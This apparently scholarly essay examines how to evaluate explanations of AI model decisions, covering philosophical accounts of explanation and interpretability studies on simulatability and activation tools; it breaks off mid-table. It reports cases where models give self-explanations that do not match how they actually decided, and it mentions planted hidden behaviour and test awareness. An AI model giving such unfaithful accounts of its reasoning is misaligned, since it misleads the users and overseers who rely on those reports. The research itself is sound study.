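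Páez also objects that nobody can verify the list. On this argument, explanations must be true, but many different settings of the weights can predict equally well, so there is no way to tell which setting produced a given output. This objection is weaker. The textbook passage that Páez quotes is about whether training data can single out one setting of the weights, which matters to someone who has to infer them, but anyone who has the file can read them. Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.1, two of the models in Mittal's study, have published weights, so a user can run them again on the same input and check that the derivation gives the same output. If a chatbot picks its words partly at random, the conditions must also include the random numbers. With a closed model, the objection holds for outsiders because the company keeps the weights secret, but the company's own staff can do the check.

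Erasmus and colleagues also offer a statistical explanation, in which details of the training process and the data explain why the network is usually accurate. Páez replies that this answers a different question, because Hempel's statistical model explains individual events. A patient who asks why the network classified her mammogram as dense learns little from hearing that the network is reliable.

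Páez also objects that nobody can make sense of the weights in terms of the features of the image. Erasmus and colleagues would class this as a failure of understanding, which it is by their definition, but it is the difficulty that matters when someone has to grade explanations. The complete list of weights accompanies every decision the network makes, right or wrong, and passes the test of derivation each time. The same weights, combined with each scan's pixel values, would get full marks for explaining both why the network called one scan dense and why it called the next one fatty. A grader who wants to know which facts about the scan mattered has to ask for a shorter derivation, and the complexity that Erasmus and colleagues set aside makes one hard to find.

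## Unification: explaining many decisions with few patterns

The covering-law criteria apply to each derivation separately, so a new set of premises for every decision scores as well as one short rule for all of them. On the unificationist account, a derivation explains only if it belongs to a set of derivations that together reach many conclusions using few patterns. *Explanatory Unification* (Kitcher 1981) presents this as an unofficial view that the logical empiricists, Hempel's movement, had sometimes suggested alongside their official one.

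### Counting facts and counting patterns

Michael Friedman published the first detailed version of the unification theory in 1974. Roche and Sober's *Explanation = unification?* quotes his main example, the kinetic theory of gases, at length. Physicists once had to accept three separate facts: that gases roughly obey the Boyle–Charles law (on pressure, volume and temperature), that they obey Graham's law (on how fast they diffuse), and that they have the heat capacities they do. In the kinetic theory, all three follow from the single fact that molecules obey the laws of mechanics. The orbits of the planets and the fall of bodies near the earth also follow from those laws. Friedman concluded that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept as given.

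The difficulty is how to count facts. Anyone can join two laws with "and" and call the result one law, or split one law into several sentences. Friedman therefore counted only statements that are acceptable independently of each other, which means roughly that someone could have enough evidence for one without having enough for the other. Experiments on gases don't support Galileo's law of falling bodies, so joining the gas law to Galileo's law with "and" still leaves two facts, and the conjunction explains neither. In 1976 Kitcher objected to the formal details, and most philosophers took his objection to be fatal. Roche and Sober show that a modified definition avoids the objection, but they find serious problems with independent acceptability itself.

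Kitcher decided to count patterns of argument instead. In the fuller statement of the theory, from 1989, Kitcher builds a pattern from three parts:

- A schematic argument is a sequence of sentences in which dummy letters replace some of the terms, as in "Organisms homozygous for A develop P". (An organism is homozygous if it has two copies of the same version of a gene.)
- Filling instructions state what may replace each letter. Here A must become the name of a version of a gene, and P the name of a trait.
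- A classification states which sentences are premises and which follow from others, and by what rules.

Kitcher's worked example is Mendel's pattern for inherited traits. Its premises specify which of two versions of a gene is dominant, which traits go with which pair of versions, which pair each member of a family tree carries, and that a parent passes on either version with probability ½. The conclusion is the share of offspring expected to show each trait. The same argument works for any trait that one gene controls in this way, whatever the species. Later geneticists extended the pattern to traits that depend on several genes.

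For Kitcher, a set of patterns then unifies more if it yields more conclusions (range), if it contains fewer patterns, and if the patterns are more stringent, meaning that an argument must meet stricter conditions to count as an instance. He also bars people from using a pattern selectively, so someone who explains the path of Mars by a certain pattern must accept the same kind of argument for Venus. This would be a useful rule for grading AI models. If a model's explanation for one approval is "high income", its explanation for refusing another applicant with a high income would have to address that income too.

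### The example lender in one pattern

The example lender's decisions fit a single pattern:

1. Applicant *a* has *i* income, *d* debt and a *p* postcode.
2. The lender approves anyone who has a high income and either low debt or a northern postcode, and refuses everyone else.
3. Therefore, the lender *r* applicant *a*.

The filling instructions allow only an applicant's name for *a*, "high" or "low" for *i* and *d*, "northern" or "non-northern" for *p*, and "approves" or "refuses" for *r*. Sentences 1 and 2 are premises, and sentence 3 follows from them by logic.

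A table with one row for each of the eight kinds of applicant contains the same information but uses eight patterns. Minimal sufficient reasons need only four. Applicants with high income and low debt are always approved, as are those with high income and a northern postcode. Anyone without a high income is always refused, and so is anyone with high debt and a postcode outside the north.

| Explanation | Patterns | Range | Stringency |
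|---|---|---|---|
| One row for each kind of applicant | 8 | all 8 kinds | high |
| Minimal sufficient reasons | 4 | all 8 kinds | high |
| The lender's rule | 1 | all 8 kinds | high |
| "The model does whatever it computes" | 1 | every decision of every model | almost none |

The last row shows why Kitcher needed a stringency requirement. "The model computed this decision, and it does whatever it computes, so it made this decision" is a single pattern that covers every decision by any model. But any decision fits its filling instructions, and nobody can fill it in without already knowing the decision. A chatbot that explains an answer by writing "given my training, this seemed the best response" uses much the same pattern.

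Stringency doesn't exclude every empty pattern, though. *Explanation and determination* (Gijsbers, 2011) describes how to construct an empty rival to any set of patterns. For the lender, the rival is the pattern "the lender *r* applicant *a*; therefore, the lender *r* applicant *a*", with filling instructions that admit only the eight conclusions that the rule yields. This pattern has the same range as the rule and is at least as stringent, but it explains each decision by restating it, which philosophers call spurious unification.

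Kitcher had seen the problem and proposed to reject any pattern that could yield every sentence if someone relaxed its filling instructions. Gijsbers answers that this test excludes some good explanations. For example, a rose may be red because John planted it and John plants only red roses, but the logical form of that argument could yield anything. The test also accepts bad patterns like the lender's circular one, since every conclusion that pattern could yield would still be about the lender.

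Gerhard Schurz and Karel Lambert offer a better defence in their own version of unificationism, developed in 1994. As Gijsbers summarizes it, they go back to counting underived facts. Deriving an observation from something else earns credit. Adding a hypothesis loses more credit than a single observation earns, and a complicated hypothesis loses more than a simple one. A circular argument earns nothing because its conclusion remains underived. An evaluator can likewise credit an explanation only for decisions that the explanation doesn't assume.

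### Putting numbers on unification

Kitcher never stated how to weigh range, fewness of patterns and stringency against one another. He allowed that for some bodies of belief there might be no right answer, but thought his incomplete criteria were enough to settle the cases philosophers actually argue about. That defence is reasonable for comparing Newton's theory with its rivals, but it doesn't help someone who has to rank a thousand explanations of a model's behaviour, many of them nearly alike, because the choice of weights may determine which one ranks first.

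*Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) offers formulas for judging explanations in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain neural networks by finding the causal steps inside them. It starts from a case in which two teams studied the same algorithmic task and published mechanisms that both looked valid but contradicted each other. To choose between such rivals, the paper draws on Bayesian statistics, Thomas Kuhn, the physicist David Deutsch and Hempel for a list of "explanatory virtues", properties that make an explanation more likely to be true.

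Co-explanation is how much better an explanation *E* predicts a set of observations together than it predicts them one at a time:

CoEx(*E*) = log [ P(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ | *E*) / ( P(*x*₁ | *E*) × … × P(*x*ₙ | *E*) ) ]

Their measure of unification, Unif(*E*), is the expected value of the same logarithm over the data that might be observed, so it doesn't depend on which data were actually observed. They measure conciseness by description length, DL(*E*) = |*E*|_B, which is the number of bits needed to state *E* to someone who already knows the background theory *B*, and a shorter length is better.

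Suppose that two applicants both have a high income, high debt and a northern postcode, and that the lender approves both. Consider three explanations:

- The lender tosses a fair coin for each applicant. Each approval has probability ½ and the pair has probability ¼, so the ratio is ¼ ÷ ¼ = 1. With logarithms to base 2, co-explanation is 0 bits.
- The lender has a fixed policy for such applicants, equally likely to be "approve them all" or "refuse them all". Each approval still has probability ½, but so does the pair. The ratio is ½ ÷ ¼ = 2, and co-explanation is 1 bit.
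- The lender follows its actual rule. Each approval has probability 1, and so does the pair. The ratio is 1, and co-explanation is 0 bits.

The true rule therefore gets the same co-explanation score as the coin and a lower one than the vague policy. Because the rule already predicts each decision with certainty, knowing one decision adds no information about another. Accuracy, the probability of the data given the explanation, ranks the three correctly, with ¼ for the coin, ½ for the vague policy and 1 for the rule. But neither measure can distinguish the rule from the eight-row table, because the rule and the table both predict every decision perfectly. So for a deterministic model, we need description length to favor a rule over a table of cases, as Kitcher's count of patterns was meant to do.

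A rule can have a longer description than the list of decisions it explains. If the sender and listener have agreed on an order for the eight kinds of applicant, the list takes 8 bits. The points system from the previous section has three point values and a threshold. If the listener already knows that the lender uses points, each value (0 to 3) takes two bits and the threshold takes four, so the rule takes 10 bits. The rule is shorter only when there are more features. For a lender that used 20 yes/no facts and the same kind of points system, the list would take 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 bits and the rule about 46. The result also depends on *B*, since a listener who had never heard of points systems would need a longer message.

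Ayonrinde and Jaburi use conspiracy theories to show why simplicity matters. A good conspiracy theory connects many odd facts through hidden common causes, so it does very well on co-explanation, but it does badly on simplicity because its defenders have to keep adding details to account for contrary evidence.

They then rate four interpretability methods. Clustering groups similar inputs or activations and treats each group alike. Sparse autoencoders describe an activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Circuit analysis traces how parts of the network produce a behaviour, and compact proofs turn an explanation into a guarantee about the model's accuracy. None of the four does well on unification. Compact proofs get a middling mark for appealing to general laws, and the other three score lower. Clustering also fails to give causal explanations. Sparse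 autoencoders have some co-explanatory power, because the same dictionary must describe every activation in a layer, but researchers can enlarge the dictionary without a clear reason. Circuit researchers mostly study one circuit at a time and seldom give credit for components that several tasks share. For example, many tasks seem to use induction heads, parts of a language model that continue a sequence by copying what followed the same text earlier.

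The two researchers assigned the ratings using a written rubric and their own judgement, not the formulas. The ratings are a fair description of what the field pays attention to, but they don't measure how unified any particular explanation is.

### Is a whole network a unifying explanation?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also grade the complete record of a network's calculations on one input. They find it accurate, precise and causal, but give it no credit for simplicity. They give it none for unification either, because each input needs its own record. Erasmus and colleagues accepted a similar explanation for the mammogram network when they argued that complexity never makes anything less explainable.

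Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, replied to them in 2022 that unificationism makes their thesis false. On Kitcher's account, a set of patterns can be more or less explanatory, depending partly on its complexity. Prasetya treats each classification by the mammogram network as an argument and applies the three measures. The patterns are stringent, because only numbers that represent pixels can replace the dummy letters. But their range is narrow, because the network classifies only breast tissue. The premises are also very numerous, because every weight counts as one and combining them into a single conjunction would be cheating. Prasetya concludes that such networks are not explainable in the unificationist sense unless someone finds a small set of principles from which the weights follow.

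The argument about range is convincing, but the one about premises is closer to Friedman's theory than to Kitcher's. Kitcher counts patterns, and the network puts every image through the same calculation, so it could count as a single stringent pattern containing millions of numbers. Most people would still agree with Prasetya that the network doesn't unify much. If they are right, the example is a reason to count description length as well as patterns. How much the network unifies would then depend on what its weights are compared with. They are far shorter than a list of outputs for every possible image, but anyone who wants to understand the network is looking for something shorter than the weights.

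Erasmus and Brunet accept that adding a description of a network can make a set of explanations less unified, but they insist that a less unified explanation is still an explanation. They also argue that Prasetya applied the theory at the wrong level. They see unification as a property of whole theories, like Newton's or Darwin's, and think AI research has achieved some of it. Gradient descent, the standard method of training networks by small corrections, applies to many different systems. The ResNet-18 design behind the mammogram network can also sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. Approximating networks with decision trees also unifies, because it works for many different networks.

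They are right that Kitcher's criteria apply to sets of arguments, but their examples change what is being explained. Gradient descent helps to explain how networks come to work, not why a particular network classified a particular scan as dense. The decision trees are more relevant, but only the technique stays the same from case to case. It produces a different tree for each network, and a patient or regulator needs the tree.

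Even the general theory of how networks learn may unify less than Erasmus and Brunet hope. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, argue that learning is context-sensitive, meaning it depends on conditions outside the system. Some ants, for instance, forage all day in mild weather but take a midday break in the heat. For a network, the context is its training data and their order. Stein and Raidl cite an experiment in which an invisible change to one training image flipped a network's predictions for 16 of 30 test images.

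Context sensitivity reduces unification on both versions of the theory. In Friedman's version, a generalization explains less if the conditions it needs are often absent. In Kitcher's, different contexts can produce different phenomena, which probably need different patterns of argument. Stein and Raidl are confident that this applies to natural systems such as ant colonies, but they leave the size of the effect open for neural networks because they know of no study that tested whether an explanation of learning still holds when the training data change. Their argument concerns learning rather than single decisions, but it gives evaluators a reason for caution, since an explanation that covers one version of a model may fail for the next version, trained on slightly different data.

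### Explanations that work on other models

Another way to test generality is to give one model's explanation to other models. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) took the chain of thought one model had written about a problem, used another model, o4-mini, to delete any explicit statement of the answer, and inserted the remaining text into a second model in place of that model's own reasoning. They then measured consistency, the share of cases in which models given the same reasoning reached the same answer.

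The experiments used five models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters and two sets of 100 problems. In the medical set, the model had to calculate a clinical value from a patient's notes. In the other, it was given five pairs of inputs and outputs and had to state the instruction that connected them. Shared reasoning raised consistency from 25% to 66% on the medical problems and from 54% to 62% on the instructions. The best results came from composite explanations, which several models wrote together. At each step, some models proposed short continuations, and another model picked the one that was least surprising under its own predictions.

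Models given the same reasoning often reached the same wrong answer. GPT-OSS-20B got 43% of the medical problems right with its own reasoning, but 24% with reasoning from the smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Nemotron. Nemotron improved from 14% to 34% with reasoning from QwQ-32B. Reinforcement learning on the medical problems could raise agreement without raising accuracy. After this training, the reasoning of a small DeepSeek model brought other models to the same answer 39% of the time, up from 11%, while their accuracy with it stayed at about 30%. For a small Llama model, both figures rose.

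Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare also rated explanations from four of the set-ups. Explanations from set-ups that produced more agreement among models tended to get higher ratings for clarity and ease of following, and agreement matched the ratings better than accuracy did. Four set-ups are too few to establish a correlation, and the participants judged the explanations but didn't have to use them.

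High consistency has at least two possible causes. The explanation may capture the structure of the problem, so that any competent reader who follows it reaches the same answer. Or the models may share a tendency, such as misreading a particular clinical formula, that leads them all to make the same mistake when they read the explanation. Pal and colleagues acknowledge that a common bias could mislead their test. The risk is considerable because four of the five models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family or derive from it, so models with different origins would make a harder test.

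Neither cause requires the explanation to be true of the model that wrote it. Claude 3.5 Haiku said it added 36 and 59 by carrying the one. That explanation would lead almost any reader to 95, though Haiku didn't do the sum that way. A justification that leaves out a planted hint could also transfer well if its argument is persuasive. Transfer is therefore good evidence that an explanation communicates a line of reasoning, which is valuable to a scientist who wants to learn from a model. But it is poor evidence of faithfulness, because the test doesn't compare the explanation with the process that produced the original answer.

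### Unifying without explaining

The flagpole is a problem for unificationists, as it was for Hempel. Kitcher replies that people already explain the sizes of all sorts of objects by how the objects came into being and what has happened to them since. Adding a second pattern that derives sizes from shadows would increase the number of patterns without adding any conclusions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Replacing the first pattern with the second would lose conclusions, since many objects cast no shadow.

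Barnes (1992), in *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry*, argues that unification still can't account for the direction of explanation. The laws of mechanics let us calculate the planets' past positions from their future ones as easily as the reverse. Both patterns of derivation have the same range and use the same kinds of premises, but people think the past explains the future and not the other way around. A unificationist could accept that physics has no preferred direction here, but Kitcher can't easily do so because he wanted to derive ordinary judgements about cause and effect from unification.

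Kitcher's kind of reply works better for many AI models than it does for planets. The three facts about an applicant always determine the lender's decision, but an approval reveals only that the applicant's income is high, and a refusal doesn't settle any of the three facts. The backward pattern, from decision to facts, therefore has a smaller range, as it does whenever a model reduces a detailed input to a simple output.

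Coincidences are more troublesome. Gijsbers imagines a list of everyone in a town that records which clubs they belong to and whether they are bald. Every member of the Rotary Club is bald. If the club is large enough, "he is in the Rotary, and all its members are bald" becomes a good unifying pattern, even though membership doesn't cause baldness. A log of an AI model's decisions can contain similar coincidences. If a lending model happened to approve all 400 people who applied on a Tuesday, the day of the week would unify those 400 decisions, even if the model never received the date.

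Schurz and Lambert handle some of these cases by adding causal knowledge to the theory and giving a bonus to arguments that run from cause to effect. Gijsbers points out that this abandons Kitcher's hope of deriving causation from unification. In *Unification and Explanation*, Schurz (2014) answers Gijsbers and other critics by treating explanation as a prototype concept, with typical examples but no strict definition. Unification could then be typical of good explanations without being enough to make an explanation good. This position is sensible, but an evaluator who accepts it needs another test for the Tuesday rule.

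Good explanations can also fail to unify. Roche and Sober give the example of a red rose and a red fire hydrant, whose colours have separate causes. Similarly, a chatbot might refuse one request because it judged it dangerous and another because it misread a word. A grader who rewarded unification would prefer a single reason for both refusals, and that reason would be wrong. Roche and Sober think unification may still be the right account of how laws explain other laws, even if it is the wrong account of how to explain single events. If so, unification is a better standard for answering the regulator, who wants to know how the lender treats northern applicants in general, than for answering the applicant who asks about her own refusal.

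## Counterfactual dependence: predicting how the decision would change

On James Woodward's interventionist account, an explanation has to show how the outcome would change if someone changed its causes. If someone changes only the date on an application, a lending model that never receives the date will make the same decision. The Tuesday rule therefore doesn't explain the 400 approvals, even though it unifies them.

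The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* describes an intervention as an experimental change to one factor that can affect the outcome only through that factor. *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II* (Hitchcock and Woodward, 2003) gives an example of a change that doesn't qualify. Someone studying how water affects a plant's height waters it with a high-pressure hose that damages the plant, so its height depends on the damage as well as the water.

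They write an explanation as an argument:

1. X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ
2. Y = g(X₁, …, Xₙ)
3. Therefore, Y = y

Line 1 gives the actual values of the causes, and line 2 states how the outcome depends on them. This resembles Hempel's covering-law argument, but line 2 doesn't have to be a law and may have exceptions in other systems. It has to be at least roughly true of the system being explained and correctly predict how the outcome would change under some intervention on the causes. For example, a formula that adds a certain height for each litre of water and each gram of fertilizer isn't a law of nature, but it helps explain a plant's height if it correctly predicts how much taller that plant would have grown with more water. Woodward calls the questions that such a formula lets people answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions".

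This definition handles several cases that caused trouble for the earlier accounts. A man who stopped taking birth control pills still wouldn't become pregnant, so the pills don't explain why he isn't pregnant. Shortening a flagpole's shadow with a second lamp wouldn't shorten the pole, so the shadow's length doesn't explain the pole's height. Likewise, overriding the lender's refusal wouldn't raise the applicant's income, so an approval doesn't explain a high income. One can also erase the zebra from a photograph and leave the dry grass it stands on, to test which of the two the savannah classifier responds to.

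### Depth as generality over changes to one system

Explanations that meet this minimum can still differ in depth. Galileo's law gives the time an object takes to fall from a given height, but it holds only near the earth's surface. Newton's laws also include the planet's mass and radius, so we can use them to calculate how long the same fall would take on Mars. Hitchcock and Woodward call an explanation deeper if its generalization stays true under a wider range of interventions. In their view, perhaps the most fundamental way to do this is to state a dependence that the shallower explanation left in the background.

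Unificationists value a different kind of generality. Joining Galileo's law to the gas law with "and" covers more systems but adds nothing about what the time of a fall depends on, so it doesn't explain the fall any better. Hitchcock and Woodward also imagine two neural circuits, one found in animals as different as snails and humans and the other in a single species of snail. The explanation of the rarer circuit can be just as deep. By the same reasoning, leading other models to the same answer, as in the experiments of Pal and colleagues, doesn't make a chain of thought a deeper explanation of the model that wrote it.

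Finding out what a change would do is easier with an AI model than with a plant. A second plant may respond to water differently from the first, but a model with fixed weights responds to an edited application exactly as it would to a real one with the same contents, apart from any randomness in word sampling. Evaluators can therefore use real cases in place of edited ones.

An explanation of a model's decision can pass a few tests by luck, so evaluators need to test it on enough changes. Hitchcock and Woodward construct a distorted version of Galileo's law that gives the right answer at a few chosen heights and wrong answers at all the heights in between. They compare it to a broken watch that is right twice a day. To exclude such formulas, they propose that an explanation should hold for every change within some range around the actual values.

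Blanchard, Vasilyeva and Lombrozo (2018), in *Stability, Breadth and Guidance*, argue that this notion of depth captures only one of two virtues, guidance, which means stating the conditions that a causal claim depends on. "High levels of low-density cholesterol cause heart disease" is more guiding than "high levels of cholesterol cause heart disease", because the high-density kind is largely harmless. The other virtue is breadth, which means holding in more circumstances. If a gene makes people take risks, "the gene causes risk-taking" is broader than "the gene causes bungee-jumping", which is true only of people who can afford to bungee-jump and live near a place to do it.

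The example lender shows why an evaluator might want both. Changing an applicant's income alters the decision in three of the four combinations of debt and postcode, while changing debt alters it in only one of the four combinations of income and postcode, high income outside the north. An explanation that mentions only income therefore includes the factor that matters in the most cases. But the regulator needs guidance, since "low debt gets people approved" omits that debt makes no difference to northern applicants.

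### Turning what-if questions into a score

An evaluator can give an explanation to an observer, called the simulator, and test how well the observer predicts the model's output on changed inputs. This measures how many what-if questions the explanation lets people answer. How well an explanation supports such predictions is called its counterfactual simulatability. Most of the researchers below used language models as simulators because people are slow and expensive.

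*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to evaluate free-form explanations in this way. In one of its examples, GPT-4 answered that a BLT is hard to get in Casablanca because the sandwich contains bacon and people in a Muslim-majority country rarely eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly is not hard to find there.

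They scored each explanation twice. Let *o*(*x*′) be the model's output on a changed input *x*′, and let *h*(*x*′) be the simulator's prediction after reading the explanation. The simulator predicts only if the explanation, together with common knowledge, implies an answer. If *C* is the set of changed inputs for which it does, then

precision = the share of inputs *x*′ in *C* for which *h*(*x*′) = *o*(*x*′)

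generality = 1 − the average similarity between pairs of inputs in *C*

Suppose the lender approves an applicant with all three advantages and gives "high income" as the reason. Taken as a rule, this implies approval for the three other kinds of applicant with a high income. The lender approves two of them, so precision is 2/3. "High income and low debt" implies approval for only one other kind of applicant, whom the lender does approve, so precision is 1. But generality is undefined, because it is calculated from pairs of inputs and here there is only one input.

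This kind of generality is close to Hitchcock and Woodward's, because it concerns changes to the input of one model. But Chen and colleagues measured similarity by comparing wording or sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning), so ten differently worded questions could get a high generality score even if they all tested the same factor.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80% on yes/no questions that require several facts. Precision was similar whether the model wrote its reasoning before or after the answer, and it didn't correlate with how plausible people found the explanation. As a check, Chen and colleagues made the model justify the answer it had rejected, and precision fell from 83.4% to 38.2%, so the score can detect a very bad explanation. But the 80% is hard to interpret, because a simulator given only the question and the original answer might have done nearly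 as well.

Later researchers therefore have the simulator predict twice, without the explanation and then with it. The uplift is the difference in accuracy:

uplift = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide this by the largest improvement that was possible:

normalized gain = uplift ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the uplift is 10 points and the normalized gain is 10/30, or one third. With the explanation, the simulator makes a third fewer errors. A negative gain means the explanation caused more errors than it corrected.

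### Do models' own explanations help?

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They turned records from seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will soon leave, or whether a car should swerve when someone will die either way. They paired each record with another from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, for a total of 7,000 pairs. Because both records were real, the changed input described a plausible patient or employee, whereas automated edits can produce medically inconsistent patients.

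Each model answered the first question and explained its answer. Five other language models then predicted its answer to the second question, with and without the explanation. Explanations from every one of the 18 models improved the predictions on average, raising accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. The normalized gain was 11% to 37%, so the best models' explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. The gain ranged from 6% for the moral dilemmas to 43% for diabetes. Larger models explained themselves better within the Qwen 3 family, but the proprietary models showed no clear trend with size.

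With a gain of a third, most prediction errors remain. This is partly because models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so even a perfect explanation wouldn't allow perfect prediction. For Qwen3-32B, a simulator that always predicted the model's most likely answer would reach a normalized gain of 78%. The actual gain was 36%, which leaves considerable room for better explanations.

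In 5 to 15% of cases, depending on the model, the explanation was misleading: all five simulators predicted wrongly after reading it. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. In the income data, misleading explanations were more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but no more common when they differed in sex, race or age. This wider pattern doesn't support the idea that models conceal their biases, though cases like the dilemma might suggest it.

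A positive uplift also doesn't prove that a model knows why it decided as it did. Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from another family's model that had given the same answer. For the GPT-5 family, the normalized gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7%, and the drop was smaller for the other four families. The difference was consistent across families, and the researchers see it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. But roughly nine tenths of the gain remained after the swap, so most of the benefit seems to come from reasons that any capable model would give for that answer.

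### Attributions against rationales

Uplift depends only on predictions, so evaluators can use it to compare very different kinds of explanation. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compares feature attributions with models' own accounts. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages. For the attributions, the researchers altered parts of the passage to see which ones affected the answer, then put the result into a fixed sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The simulator, GPT-5-mini, predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to the share of exactly correct predictions.

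| Explanation | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |
| Most influential sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Self-explanation after the answer | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Influential parts, reworded by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Most influential word | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |

Simply stating the most influential sentence was several times as useful to the simulator as a fluent explanation the model wrote after answering. Single words gave the simulator too little context, and rewriting the attributions in smoother prose removed most of their value. A grader who preferred the more readable explanation would often have chosen the less useful one.

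Chain of thought did best, but this doesn't show that it was the most faithful. When the simulator used Llama's chain of thought to predict the other two models, the average gain was still 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. Much of the benefit came from information about the passage, which reveals little about the model. In one example, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The simulator correctly inferred that the model would decline to answer, because the chain of thought mentioned that the passage describes only an Office of Western Medicine.

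The ranking also depends on the task. On the kind of yes/no questions Chen and colleagues used, *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) found no advantage for chain of thought over explanations written afterwards.

### Explanations of behaviour nobody planned

Users often want to know why a chatbot did something odd in an ordinary conversation, which is less neatly structured than a medical record or reading test. Karvonen and colleagues built a pipeline to find and study such cases. They collected 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged unexpected behaviour that occurred in at least 30% of the responses and wrote a yes/no question to detect it. It then edited the prompt in about 10 to 15 ways and collected 30 new responses to each version, and another model counted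 how often the behaviour occurred.

The investigator traced Gemma's mistake about the randomNum function to the parameter names "max" and "min" by changing the names and measuring how often the mistake recurred. Replacing both with neutral names almost eliminated it, and further edits made the explanation more useful for predicting Gemma's answers. Replacing only "max" reduced the error rate from 87% to about 17%, and replacing only "min" reduced it to about 7%, so the mistake depended mainly on the two names occurring together. Using "upper" and "lower" instead gave a rate of 57%. The rate was still 73% when the investigator kept the original names but added a comment explaining what the parameters really do.

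Karvonen and colleagues then took up to four edits from each investigation and made each one into a claim of the form "this edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points". They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out those in between. The false claims were plausible, because each came from an edit the investigator had chosen to try. Language models then removed claims that had vague causes, weren't reproduced in another run of the experiment, or came from edits that changed more than one thing. This left 1,294 claims for Gemma-3-27B.

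The researchers used these claims to test whether examining the model's activations helps predict its behavior. A predictor read the conversation and estimated how likely each claim was to be true. It could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read the activations. The tools were an activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations), a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder. The table shows the chance that the predictor rated a random true claim above a random false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

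| Predictor | Conversation only | With activation oracle | With natural language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped, and two made Gemini clearly worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, and for the full, unfiltered set of claims. Neither more tool calls nor a night of automated attempts to improve the instructions helped.

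The main reason seems to be that the tools showed what the model was representing but almost never what its behaviour depended on. The natural language autoencoder's text explicitly linked the cause to the behaviour for three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues were common, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

Some of the clues were misleading. A user asked Gemma what goals streamers set on Twitch, a video site, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder's text was about famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference. In another case, Gemma recommended building a chatbot on a model that can't generate text. The autoencoder's text contained no sign that Gemma was representing this limitation,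 which helped the predictor correctly conclude that reminding Gemma that chatbots must reply in natural language wouldn't change the recommendation.

The same kinds of tool have helped auditors find hidden behaviour that researchers had planted by fine-tuning a model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that such training often leaves a conspicuous trace, such as a secret word that is active inside the model but absent from the prompt. But the cause of a natural mistake is usually an ordinary part of the prompt, which we would expect to find in the activations anyway.

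The predictors could read the model's activations but not alter them, because altering them would come close to running the experiment they were supposed to predict. The negative result therefore doesn't apply to methods that intervene inside the model or trace its circuits. The test also covers only behaviour whose cause a clean edit can reveal, and anyone with access to the model could try that edit instead of relying on an explanation. Developers need the tools most when no such edit exists, for instance to find out whether a model suspected that it was being tested. The researchers argue that failure on the easier cases is a bad sign for the harder ones. That is reasonable, though a tool that is poor at identifying causes could still be good at detecting a suspicion.

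Self-explanations did no better than the tools. When Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B explained their own unexpected behaviour without special training, their explanations did not improve the predictions of any of five simulators. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the contrast with Mayne's results may come from differences between the tasks. A patient's record contains about ten labelled facts, any of which might matter, but in a long conversation the cause can be something nobody would think to mention. Qwen3-8B, asked to choose two shows from a list of 14, picked *Phineas and Ferb* every time, and its chain of thought cited the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

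### When changing one thing changes nothing

Most counterfactual tests change one thing at a time, which can hide a cause. The lender's applicant with all three advantages would still get the loan if either her debt were high or she lived outside the north, but not if both were true. A tester who changed one fact at a time would conclude that neither her debt nor her location matters.

This problem comes from tests that try only some of the possible interventions, not from Woodward's account. In Hitchcock and Woodward's form of explanation, an intervention can set several causes at once, and the lender's full rule correctly predicts what happens when it does.

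The effect on scores can be large. Suppose a simulator given an explanation treats the stated reason as the whole rule and predicts that the lender will approve exactly those applicants who fit it. Without an explanation, it predicts that the decision will stay the same.

| What the simulator reads | Correct on the 3 single changes | Correct on the 6 changes to one or two facts |
|---|---|---|
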